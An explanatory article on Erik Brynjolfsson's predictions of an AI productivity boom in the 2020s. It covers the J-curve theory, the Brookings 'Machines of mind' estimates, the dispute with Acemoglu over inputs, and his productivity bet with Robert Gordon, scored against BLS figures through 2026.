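# Erik Brynjolfsson's predictions of an AI productivity boom in the 2020s

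## Productivity growth, its slowdown after 2005, and the J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, has studied computers and productivity since the early 1990s. Since before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he has predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would end a long slowdown in US productivity growth during the 2020s. He bases the prediction on a theory of why powerful technologies take decades to show up in economic statistics. He developed the theory from 2017 onward with Daniel Rock, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, and Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago.

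### What productivity measures

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. The headline US figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three quarters of GDP. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital combined. Economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting the part of output growth that extra hours and equipment can account for. They treat the rest as a rough measure of technology and efficiency.

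A bakery can get more bread out of an hour's work by buying a second oven (capital deepening), by employing more experienced bakers (a change in labor composition), or by running the same shop better (TFP). Growth in a whole country's labor productivity divides in the same way, as Brookings (2020) explained:

labor productivity growth = TFP growth + capital deepening + labor composition

Capital deepening's contribution to labor productivity growth is the growth rate of capital per hour multiplied by capital's share of income. If capital per hour grows 3 percent a year and owners of capital receive a third of income, capital deepening adds one percentage point. A company that buys AI servers can therefore raise labor productivity without raising TFP. TFP rises when a busy economy works its people and machines harder, but utilization-adjusted TFP removes that effect.

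Differences of a percentage point or so in annual productivity growth compound over time. Over ten years, growth of 1.5 percent a year raises output per hour by 16 percent, while growth of 2.8 percent raises it by 32 percent. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at the slower rate and about 25 at the faster one.

### The slowdown and the 2017 paradox

US labor productivity grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, according to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. They first presented the paper in September 2017. In a 2020 brief, *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock estimated that if the earlier pace had lasted through 2019, US GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion, or roughly a fifth, higher by the end of that year.

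The slowdown does not depend much on the choice of dates. US business-sector productivity grew 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, compared with 2.5 percent from 1950 to 2009, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022). The slowdown was not limited to the United States, and the 2008 financial crisis does not fully explain it. In the paradox paper's data, productivity growth slowed in 28 of 30 rich countries even with 2008 and 2009 left out.

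Productivity growth remained slow while machine learning improved quickly. On ImageNet, a standard test of labeling photographs, software's error rate fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to under 5 percent in 2016, about the human level. The economist Robert Solow had remarked on a similar mismatch in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations for the new mismatch.

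The simplest explanation was that the hopes for AI were false. AI might disappoint as nuclear power did, which never became too cheap to meter. Robert Gordon, the best-known pessimist about growth, held a similar view. He thought the computer-driven speedup of 1995 to 2004 was a one-off and that slow growth is normal.

Mismeasurement was a more popular explanation in Silicon Valley. People spend hours a day on free or nearly free digital services that add little to measured GDP. But GDP also left out much of the value of radio, antibiotics and vaccines. Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the share of value left out had grown much larger, and several studies using different data concluded that it was not the main cause.

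Another possible explanation for slow productivity growth was that the gains from AI were concentrated in a few firms. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were online ad targeting and automated trading, where much of what one firm wins another loses. Such uses can enrich the technology's owners while adding little to national output. The three economists granted that gaps between leading and average firms had widened, but saw no proof that firms were wasting enough in competing for the gains to cancel out the benefits.

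They favored implementation lags because these could explain how the technology could be as good as it looked while the statistics were also right. They argued that AI is a general purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity or computing, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Such a technology raises productivity only after firms have installed a lot of it and found new ways of working with it. Brynjolfsson had seen this in individual firms. In 2003 he and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity benefits of firms' computer spending grew with the length of time over which they measured them, and peaked after about seven years. Firms installing large planning systems typically spent several times more on redesigning work and training staff than on the hardware and software.

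To argue for optimism, the paper also had to address the assumption that a slow decade of productivity growth predicts another. Using US data from 1948 to 2016, it regressed average productivity growth over ten years on growth over the previous ten. The earlier decade explained under 1 percent of the variation in labor productivity growth. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 50 observations are overlapping averages that cover only six or seven separate decades, and the margin of error leaves room for a fair amount of persistence. The result weakens confident predictions of continued slow growth but gives no positive reason to expect a boom.

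To give a positive reason to expect faster growth, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gains from particular uses of AI. The US private sector employed 122 million people in 2016, including 3.5 million who drove vehicles. If self-driving technology let 1.5 million drivers do the work of those 3.5 million, 120 million people could produce what 122 million had. Productivity would rise by 1.7 percent, or 0.17 percentage points a year over a decade. Automating 60 percent of call-center work would add another 1 percent in total. Together, these gains would add less than 0.3 points a year, under a fifth of the gap between annual productivity growth of 1.3 percent and 2.8 percent. Most of a boom would have to come from the reorganization and further inventions that a general purpose technology sets off, which are much harder to estimate.

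### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve, named for its shape on a chart, describes how the cost of reorganization affects measured productivity. A firm adopting AI pays people to redesign processes, write software and train staff. This work builds intangible capital, meaning lasting assets that are not physical. Statisticians count the hours worked as input but miss much of the capital as output, so measured productivity falls at first. Later, the capital helps produce goods that they do count, but they still leave it out of the inputs, so measured productivity grows faster than true productivity.

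If a firm whose staff can make 100 units in 100 hours diverts 5 of those hours to redesigning the work, its measured output falls 5 percent, to 95 units. That measure leaves out the redesign, which the firm produced instead of the other 5 units. Once the redesign is finished, the staff make 110 units in the same 100 hours. Measured output per hour rises from 0.95 to 1.10 units, or about 16 percent, but the true gain over the original 1.00 is 10 percent.

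Suppose instead that the firm always spends 5 percent of its hours on redesign. It makes 95 units before the improvement and 104.5 after it, a rise of exactly 10 percent. Invisible investment distorts measured growth only when its share of the firm's hours changes.

The published version of the theory, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turns this into a correction for official TFP. In the compact form that Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of lecture slides, used to present the joint work, it reads:

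T = (1 − η) × M + η × (I − K)

T is true TFP growth, M is measured TFP growth, and η is unmeasured intangible investment as a share of total output (which includes that investment). I is the growth rate of intangible investment, and K is the growth rate of the capital stock. True growth is a weighted combination of measured growth and how fast intangible investment is growing relative to the capital stock. This compact version assumes that intangible and ordinary capital grow at the same rate.

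Suppose, for illustration, that η is 5 percent, measured TFP grows 1 percent a year and capital grows 3 percent. In the first half of the J, while intangible investment grows 15 percent a year, true TFP growth is 0.95 + 0.05 × 12, or 1.55 percent, so the measured figure is too low. In the second half, when intangible investment stops growing, true growth is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3, or 0.8 percent, so the measured figure is too high. Part of the upswing is therefore a statistical effect rather than new efficiency.

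Since nobody records intangible investment directly, the three economists inferred it from share prices. When a dollar of some kind of capital was associated with more than a dollar of stock-market value, they attributed the excess to intangible assets that accompany that capital. A dollar of research and development was associated with roughly two dollars of market value. For computers, Syverson's slides use a ratio of ten to one, based on earlier work that found about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, give or take $4. With this method, correcting for intangibles tied to computer hardware and software puts US TFP 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. Software accounts for most of the difference.

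That figure is a gap in the level of TFP that built up over about half a century, so it averages only around 0.3 percentage points a year. It also depends on investors pricing firms correctly. If part of a technology company's value reflects monopoly profits or exuberance, the method wrongly counts that part as intangible capital.

Syverson asked on a slide whether the J-curve explains the slowdown after 2004, and answered "No". Correcting for intangible investment makes the slowdown larger, at least through 2018, because the correction adds more to growth before 2004 than after. In the first version of the theory, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that intangible investment of about three or four times the visible spending on AI could account for the whole shortfall in 2017 output. But AI spending had been far smaller only a few years before, so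 it could not have had much effect on the earlier figures. The 2020 brief therefore went too far when it suggested that slow growth at the time seemed to be due to a buildup of intangible assets. Lags may still explain the disappointing years, but in the simpler sense that firms had not yet put much of the new technology to use.

In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) applied the share-price method to listed firms in five countries. They found that intangibles tied to software hid up to 1.4 percentage points of TFP growth in the United States, and much less in France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. They take this as a sign that official figures overstated the slowdown of the 2010s, especially in the United States. But productivity also stagnated in the other four countries, where there was far less hidden investment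 to explain it.

### Electrification and the missing date

The electric motor is the favorite precedent for a long lag. In 1919, about thirty years after alternating-current systems became standard, more than half of American factories still had no electric power. Early adopters mainly wanted cheaper power from a central source. The large gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the floor around the flow of materials and made assembly lines practical. This layout, which looks obvious now, took up to thirty years to spread. Brynjolfsson drew the parallel himself in *A calm before the AI productivity storm*, telling Relihan, "We think AI may be in the early part of the J-curve now."

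The paradox paper compares US labor productivity from 1890 to 1940, the age of electricity and the internal combustion engine, with the figures since 1970. Both series begin with about 25 years of slow growth, followed by a decade of faster growth (1915 to 1924 in the first, 1995 to 2004 in the second) and then a slump. In the older series, growth recovered to 2.7 percent a year between 1933 and 1940. A general purpose technology can evidently raise productivity in more than one wave, but this is a single historical case, and its second wave coincides with the recovery from the Great Depression. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that it offers "no guarantee" of a repeat.

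A more serious problem is that the theory does not specify how long the lag lasts. If productivity growth had stayed near 1.3 percent through the 2020s, a believer could have said that firms were still reorganizing, and a skeptic could have said that the hopes were false all along. A thirty-year lag that began with the image recognition advances of the early 2010s would last into the 2040s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded in the 2020 brief that they did not know "when (or if)" faster growth would come, and that optimism about technologies in early use is hard to falsify until decades have passed. Only a forecast with a number and a date can be proved wrong within a reasonable time, and Brynjolfsson later made such forecasts, beginning with an essay in 2021.

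## The 2021 essay and the 2023 Brookings report

In June 2021, seventeen months before ChatGPT, Brynjolfsson and the economist Georgios Petropoulos published an essay in MIT Technology Review predicting a productivity surge that would "match or surpass the boom times of the 1990s". That meant a return to productivity growth of about 2.8 percent a year, more than double the recent pace. The Brussels think tank Bruegel reposted the essay on June 10 as *The coming productivity boom*.

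Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos set no deadline for the surge and did not say how long it would last. But they wrote that most countries in the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, were just passing the lowest point of the productivity J-curve. That placed the upturn in the early 2020s.

The newest evidence in the 2021 essay was a US Bureau of Labor Statistics report that labor productivity grew 5.4 percent in the first quarter of 2021, which the essay took as the start of a lasting trend. The 5.4 percent is an annualized rate, meaning how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. Productivity actually rose about 1.3 percent in those three months. Quarterly rates swing widely even in normal times, and in early 2021 the economy was still reopening after covid-19 closures, so the figure was not enough to distinguish a new trend from a rebound.

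They cited their own research for the J-curve claim but gave no numbers. The claim fits poorly with Syverson's conclusion that hidden investment did not explain the US productivity slowdown after 2004. If that investment had reduced measured growth only a little, measured growth had little to regain when the investment paid off.

They gave three reasons to expect a bigger and faster J-curve than in the past:

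- Several technologies had advanced at once. Besides AI and cloud computing, they listed messenger RNA vaccines, software that predicts the shapes of proteins, and cheaper solar power.
- The pandemic had squeezed a decade of digital change, such as remote work, into less than a year. They added that even Robert Gordon was more optimistic this time.
- US government spending and low interest rates would push unemployment from 5.8 percent in May 2021 back toward 4 percent. When workers are scarce, wages rise, and firms have more reason to adopt technology that saves labor.

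AI is the main factor only in the technology argument. A boom caused by remote work or a tight labor market would also have matched the forecast's number, so a match alone would not show that AI had caused the boom.

The 2021 essay discussed an older kind of AI, machine learning for vision, speech, prediction and diagnosis, and did not mention software that writes prose or computer code. In a 2021 talk, which Brown reported in *How to prepare for the AI productivity boom*, Brynjolfsson said that businesses needed to change how they worked, but needed no more technical advances, to see "enormous effects on productivity and wages". Any gains from ChatGPT and its successors would therefore come from a technology that the 2021 forecast did not rely on.

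### "Machines of mind"

Brynjolfsson later made a more specific argument based on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. He wrote *Machines of mind* (2023) for the Brookings Institution with Martin Baily, an economist there, and Anton Korinek, who specializes in the economics of AI. They argued that these models would raise productivity both by making existing work more efficient, which raises the level of output, and by speeding up innovation, which raises its growth rate.

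For the level channel they used Hulten's theorem: in competitive markets, a productivity gain in one activity raises total output by about the gain times that activity's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of the economy and bookkeepers become 10 percent more productive, total output rises by about 0.2 percent. Baily and his co-authors supposed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work accounts for about 60 percent of the economy:

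0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18 percent more output

The 18 percent is a one-time rise, so its effect on annual growth depends on how long it takes. Spread over ten years, it adds about 1.7 percentage points a year, which would be a boom on the scale of the 1990s. Over twenty years it adds about 0.8 points a year, which would be a moderate improvement. The version of *Machines of mind* that Brookings posted on May 5, 2023, gave no time span in this calculation, although one of its charts spread the 18 percent over ten years. The May 10 revision added "over a decade or two" to the calculation.

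The growth channel works through the people who invent things and the managers who put inventions to use. If productivity is growing 2 percent a year and AI makes the cognitive labor behind that growth 20 percent more productive, growth rises to 2.4 percent. The three economists considered this ultimately the more important channel, because the extra growth compounds for as long as it lasts.

The 2023 Brookings report says that the economy would be 5 percent larger after a decade, but the correct figure is about 4 percent. Growth of 2 percent a year for ten years takes an economy from 100 to 121.9, and growth of 2.4 percent takes it to 126.8, which is 4 percent more. The 5 percent figure may come from dividing the gap of 4.9 by the starting value of 100. This small error matters less than the calculation's assumption that innovation is proportional to the productivity of the people doing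 it. Laboratory experiments, regulators and customers can all delay an invention that AI helped to produce quickly.

The report's chart combines the channels into three paths over twenty years. The baseline is the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 1.5 percent growth a year. "Level" adds the 18 percent gain over the first ten years. "Level+Growth" also adds a full percentage point to annual growth throughout. Converted into yearly rates, the paths look like this:

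| Path | Growth per year, first ten years | Growth per year, next ten years | Total growth over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5% | 1.5% | 35% |
| Level | 3.2% | 1.5% | 59% |
| Level+Growth | 4.2% | 2.5% | 93% |

(The report gives the baseline total as 33 percent, but 1.5 percent a year for twenty years compounds to 35.)

In their first decade, both AI paths show faster productivity growth than the 2.8 percent of 1995 to 2004. The extra percentage point in "Level+Growth" is more than the report's own rule implies. Under that rule, if cognitive workers became 30 percent more productive, growth of 1.5 percent would rise by 30 percent, or 0.45 points. The first-decade rate would then be about 3.7 percent instead of 4.2.

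Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek did not present these paths as forecasts. They called the level channel's inputs illustrative and the chart schematic. They did consider Goldman Sachs's suggestion that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent "reasonable", though very uncertain. Goldman assumed the full gain would take ten years, which is about 0.7 percentage points a year. Adding that to the US baseline gives 2.2 percent, clearly better than the 2010s but short of the boom Brynjolfsson had predicted two years earlier.

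They also expected delays. Small firms might adopt the technology slowly, workers might fear for their jobs, and rules in medicine, finance and law could hold it back. But they noted that AI reaches users as software over the existing internet, and that people can operate it in plain language. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months. These are good reasons to expect quick adoption, but according to the J-curve theory, most of the delay comes from the reorganization that follows, which quick adoption does not shorten by itself.

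Finally, they warned that official figures would miss part of the gain. Statisticians sometimes assume that the output of knowledge work rises in proportion to hours worked, which rules out any measured productivity growth. Under that assumption, an economist who uses AI to write deeper analyses adds nothing to measured GDP. Baily and his co-authors called this "silent productivity growth" but did not estimate its size. The flaw in the statistics is real, but defenders of the forecast could also cite it if the measured boom fails to arrive.

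### The call center study

The main evidence in "Machines of mind" that gains in laboratory tasks carry over to ordinary workplaces came from a study of customer support that Brynjolfsson had finished a few weeks earlier with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of MIT. The study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,179 support agents as a large software company gave them an AI assistant. The assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet.

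With the assistant, agents resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34 percent, while the most experienced and skilled gained very little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. In a version from late 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for less skilled agents at about 30 percent. In the final paper, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025, the average gain was 15 percent in a sample of 5,172 agents.

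The researchers think the software had learned the best agents' habits and passed them on. Two findings support this. Weaker agents began to write more like strong ones, and agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains during its outages. The quality of the best agents' conversations fell slightly.

The study is strong evidence about one company because it measured real work over months, on a scale that few studies of generative AI had reached by 2023. But customer support suits the technology unusually well, because the work consists of typed conversations about recurring problems and the software can learn from thousands of recorded examples. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond cautioned that they had not designed the study to show effects on total employment or wages. "Machines of mind" assumed a 30 percent gain for all cognitive workers, which is close to what the novices in the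 study achieved and about twice the study's average gain.

### The dispute over inputs

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, applied Hulten's theorem to the same question and got a far smaller answer. Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France then reused Acemoglu's formula with other inputs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write it as a product of four terms:

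TFP gain over ten years = share of the economy in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI pays × average saving in labor costs × labor's share of the value those tasks produce

The inputs appear side by side in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool last updated in November 2026:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
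| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of value | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Acemoglu's total is 0.07 percentage points a year, too little to notice in the productivity figures, while Aghion and Bunel's is 0.68 points, close to the Goldman estimate. The gap is tenfold because each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is somewhat higher than Acemoglu's, and the differences multiply.

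The largest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of whether a language model could greatly cut the time each task takes, while Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. Aghion and Bunel admit that their figure does not measure a share of GDP, so it is the weakest of their inputs.

Aghion and Bunel have a better case on the share of tasks exposed to AI that would be profitable to automate. Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent comes from research on computer vision at the prices of the time, and using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will get no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall 22 percent a year, in line with recent experience, and the share reaches about 50 percent within the decade. However, that change alone raises Acemoglu's estimate of the ten-year productivity gain only from 0.66 to 1.4 percent.

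Both calculations used Brynjolfsson's own call center study. Acemoglu averaged its 14 percent gain with a 40 percent gain in a writing experiment to get 27 percent. Aghion and Bunel used 25 percent for the call center, because the agents' gains grew over their first months with the assistant. They also included an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because the task was so narrow.

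"Machines of mind" used only two terms to calculate its 18 percent gain, with no deduction for tasks where AI costs more than it saves. Counting only the share of tasks where AI saves money would cut the gain to 9 percent using Aghion and Bunel's figure of 50 percent, or to about 4 percent using Acemoglu's 23 percent. The 60 percent share for cognitive work also looks high, because Baily and his co-authors measured it by wages, and wages of all kinds make up only about 60 percent of US output.

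Some optimists reply that the savings term is out of date because newer models do much more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in consulting, data analysis and management, projects further improvement in the models, and estimates a 20 percent gain over ten years. This figure is less reliable than it looks because it is the product of the exposed share, the labor share and a productivity boost of 175 percent, with no deduction for tasks where using AI would not be profitable. The calculation also uses the boost where Acemoglu's formula uses a percentage cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent.

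In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) used data on 65 US industries, rather than a single average for the whole economy, to estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They allowed for the Baumol effect, the tendency of slow-improving industries to take up a growing share of spending as fast-improving ones get cheaper.

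Another reply is that the formula counts only savings in producing today's goods and services. It ignores any help that AI gives to invention, the growth channel described in "Machines of mind". Aghion and Bunel call their estimate a lower bound for that reason. But they also note that testing could slow this channel, since someone must still test the millions of new materials that software can propose. They add that a few large firms control the data and computing power AI needs, and could use that control to keep out competitors.

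Neither side has moved much. In June 2026 Acemoglu expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). In September 2026 Korinek, by then at the AI company Anthropic, published three scenarios with colleagues in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The MIT Stone Center converted these into additions to TFP growth of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year through 2030. The lowest is not far from Acemoglu's estimate, while the highest would by itself exceed the boom of the 1990s. Most of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become and how widely firms will use it, and Hulten's theorem cannot settle either question.

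### More conditional forecasts

Brynjolfsson himself described a low-growth future seven months after "Machines of mind". He and Gabriel Unger, then a postdoctoral fellow at his lab, set out two paths for productivity in *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

On the low path, only large firms use AI much, mainly to replace workers in ways that save little, as supermarkets do with self-checkout machines. The displaced workers move to less productive jobs. Managers fail to reorganize, and strict regulation or copyright disputes slow the technology down. On the high path, AI takes on a substantial share of most workers' tasks and frees them to work on new problems. It also speeds up research, which permanently raises the growth rate.

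Brynjolfsson and Unger attached no growth rates or probabilities to the paths, but they wrote that the worse one was the path of least resistance and that reaching the better one would take good policy. This is a considerable change from 2021, when Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos described a boom whose ingredients were already in place. Unlike the 2021 essay, the 2023 report is consistent with a decade of slow growth.

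Baily became more cautious too. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), he, two Federal Reserve economists and a Brookings colleague compared generative AI with the light bulb, the electric dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb made work safer and easier, but its direct effect on growth ended once every workplace had one. The dynamo led to a long series of further inventions and factory redesigns, which kept growth higher for longer. The microscope made research itself more productive. In the terms of "Machines of mind", the light bulb works only through the level channel, while the microscope works through the growth channel.

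They found substantial evidence that generative AI has the features of both the dynamo and the microscope, and expected it to raise the level of productivity. They declined to predict how fast, since economies have usually taken a long time to absorb such technologies. They cited a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 80 percent of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on overall earnings. They wrote that generative AI might bring a boom like that of the late 1990s or might disappoint, and that it was "too early to adopt either view with confidence". They thought hopes for another boom should be tempered because productivity had grown only modestly while machine learning and cloud computing, the digital technologies Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos had relied on in 2021, matured.

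## The bet with Robert Gordon and the productivity figures from 2020 to 2026

Brynjolfsson's most precise forecast is a bet with Robert Gordon, the Northwestern University economist who thinks slow growth is normal. They registered it on Long Bets, a website for public long-term wagers. Brynjolfsson predicted that US private nonfarm business productivity would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year, on average, from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser will give $400 to charities recommended by GiveWell. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet".

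The staffing company Kelly Services, in *Technology & innovation*, dates the bet to 2020. Brynjolfsson's argument on the site included the digital changes that covid-19 had forced on businesses, so the pandemic had already begun. He otherwise argued, as he did in the 2021 essay, that AI is a general purpose technology and that the economy was reaching the rising part of the J-curve.

Gordon based his case on the historical record. Productivity had grown only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson needed growth to speed up by more than 60 percent to win. Gordon did expect AI to raise productivity, but not as much as electricity or computers had. In the 2025 interview with Marketplace, he pointed out that smartphones and the app economy had arrived during two decades of modest growth. He considered them minor compared with the replacement of horses by trucks and trains by airplanes.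 Like Acemoglu, he also doubted that AI could automate a large enough share of work to move the national figures much.

Andrew McAfee is Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author and co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, with him. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, McAfee calls 1.8 percent "a lofty benchmark" (McAfee, 2026). That rate is high compared with the 2010s, but it is below the 2.2 percent average since 1947 and a percentage point below the 2.8 percent of 1995 to 2004. Brynjolfsson can therefore win the bet without the boom he and Petropoulos predicted.

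### The pandemic swings and the growth that followed

The table shows how output, hours and productivity changed each year. The figures for 2020 to 2022 come from annual averages of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity, output, and hours worked indexes, nonfarm business*. The later figures come from the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on November 5.

| Period | Output | Hours worked | Labor productivity |
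|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7% | −7.5% | 5.2% |
| 2021 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 2.5% | 4.0% | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Productivity jumped in 2020 because hours fell much more than output. In the second quarter, output fell 9 percent and hours fell 14 percent. Pandemic closures hit restaurants, hotels and shops hardest, and an hour of work there produces less, in dollars, than in most other businesses. Losing these low-wage jobs raises average productivity even if nobody becomes more productive.

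Suppose an economy has 80 hours of office work, which produces $80 an hour, and 20 hours of restaurant work, which produces $30 an hour. The average is $70 an hour. If half the restaurant work disappears, the average rises about 6 percent, to about $74, although each remaining worker produces the same amount as before. When the restaurants rehire, the average falls back to $70.

Rehiring of this kind helps to explain the fall in productivity in 2022, but probably not all of it. Compared with their pre-pandemic levels, total hours were already within half a percent at the end of 2021, while productivity was still 6 percent higher. Over the next six months, output fell 0.6 percent and hours rose 1.5 percent, so businesses were adding staff while sales stalled. In early 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2023) reported that productivity had been lower than a year earlier for five quarters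 in a row, for the first time on record. By then, productivity growth since the start of the bet had fallen to almost exactly 1.8 percent a year.

The recovery since then looks different from the jump of 2020. Output has grown by 2 to 3 percent a year while hours have hardly grown, and a collapse in low-wage work has not raised average productivity as it did in 2020. The recovery has also lasted three and a half years, which is a long time for a rebound.

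Productivity rose at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Quarterly rates vary too much for one to mean much on its own. The rate was 4.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.2 percent in the following quarter. Comparing business cycles is more useful. Productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since the fourth quarter of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. That is a clear improvement of 0.7 percentage points, but it only brings growth back to its average since 1947.

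These numbers will change. The bureau will publish a revised third-quarter figure on December 8, and it makes larger revisions when it receives better data on jobs and GDP. It first put its productivity index for the third quarter of 2025 at 118.0 and has since raised it 1.3 percent, to 119.5, because it cut its estimate of hours worked and raised its estimate of output. Its estimate of productivity growth in 2024 was 2.7 percent in early 2025 and has since risen to 3.2 percent. The large revisions so far have favored Brynjolfsson, but later ones could go the other way.

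### Who is winning the bet

The bet can be scored from the bureau's index, which sets the average for 2017 at 100. The index was 104.7 in the first quarter of 2020 and 121.9 in the third quarter of 2026, six and a half years later:

(121.9 / 104.7)^(1/6.5) − 1 = 2.4 percent a year

Brynjolfsson is well ahead. To find what he still needs, take the level that growth of 1.8 percent a year would produce by the end of 2029, which is nine and three-quarter years after the start:

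104.7 × 1.018^9.75 = 124.6

The index has three and a quarter years left to rise from 121.9 to 124.6, which takes growth of only 0.7 percent a year.

The wording leaves some doubt about the starting point. If the average should include growth during the first quarter of 2020, the count starts from the fourth quarter of 2019, when the index was 105.1. Productivity dipped in early 2020 as the pandemic arrived, so this reading is slightly harder on Brynjolfsson. The same method gives the growth needed from now on for each target:

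| Average for the 2020s | Growth needed, counting from Q1 2020 | Growth needed, counting from Q4 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (the bet) | 0.7% a year | 0.9% a year |
| 2.8% (the pace of 1995 to 2004) | 3.7% a year | 4.0% a year |

The word "private" in the bet makes less difference. It excludes government-run businesses such as the Postal Service, which the headline quarterly figure includes. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a yearly series kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, productivity grew 2.3 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, close to the headline rates.

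Brynjolfsson could still lose. Growth of 0.7 percent a year is slower than in the 2010s, but productivity grew at about that pace from the third quarter of 2020 to the fourth quarter of 2023, also three and a quarter years. A repeat would leave the bet nearly tied, though that stretch began near the top of the pandemic jump, and nothing similar is inflating the figures today. A large downward revision could also erase his lead. The index is now 3.7 percent above the path that the bet requires, so the revision would have to be almost three times as large as the recent 1.3 percent one.

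Kelly Services reported in May 2026 that Gordon said he was "clearly going to lose" the bet. He also estimated that about a third of US white-collar jobs would change or disappear within five years, which is hard to reconcile with his remark to Marketplace a year earlier that AI is "not going to be a revolution". As of August 2026, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning. That looks too low given the growth he still needs, and only 14 people had contributed to the forecast.

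### Has the boom arrived?

The 2021 essay is harder to judge because it gave no dates. If its prediction of matching or surpassing the 1990s applies to the whole decade, it will probably prove wrong. Productivity would have to grow 3.7 to 4.0 percent a year through 2029, which means matching the strong third quarter of 2026 in each of the next thirteen quarters.

Few people expect productivity to grow that fast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in each group was that GDP would grow 2.5 percent a year. If hours worked keep growing 0.4 percent a year and productivity grows 3.7 percent, nonfarm business output would grow about 4.1 percent. That sector is three quarters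 of the economy, so GDP would grow about 3.1 percent even if the rest did not grow.

A more generous reading asks only whether growth has reached the pace of the 1990s at some point since the essay. Here the answer depends on the starting date:

| Starting quarter | Why it might matter | Growth per year to Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | Last quarter before the pandemic | 2.2% |
| Q1 2020 | Start of the bet | 2.4% |
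| Q2 2021 | Publication of the essay | 1.7% |
| Q2 2023 | Publication of "Machines of mind" | 2.8% |
| Q3 2024 | Latest two years | 2.3% |
| Q3 2025 | Latest year | 2.1% |

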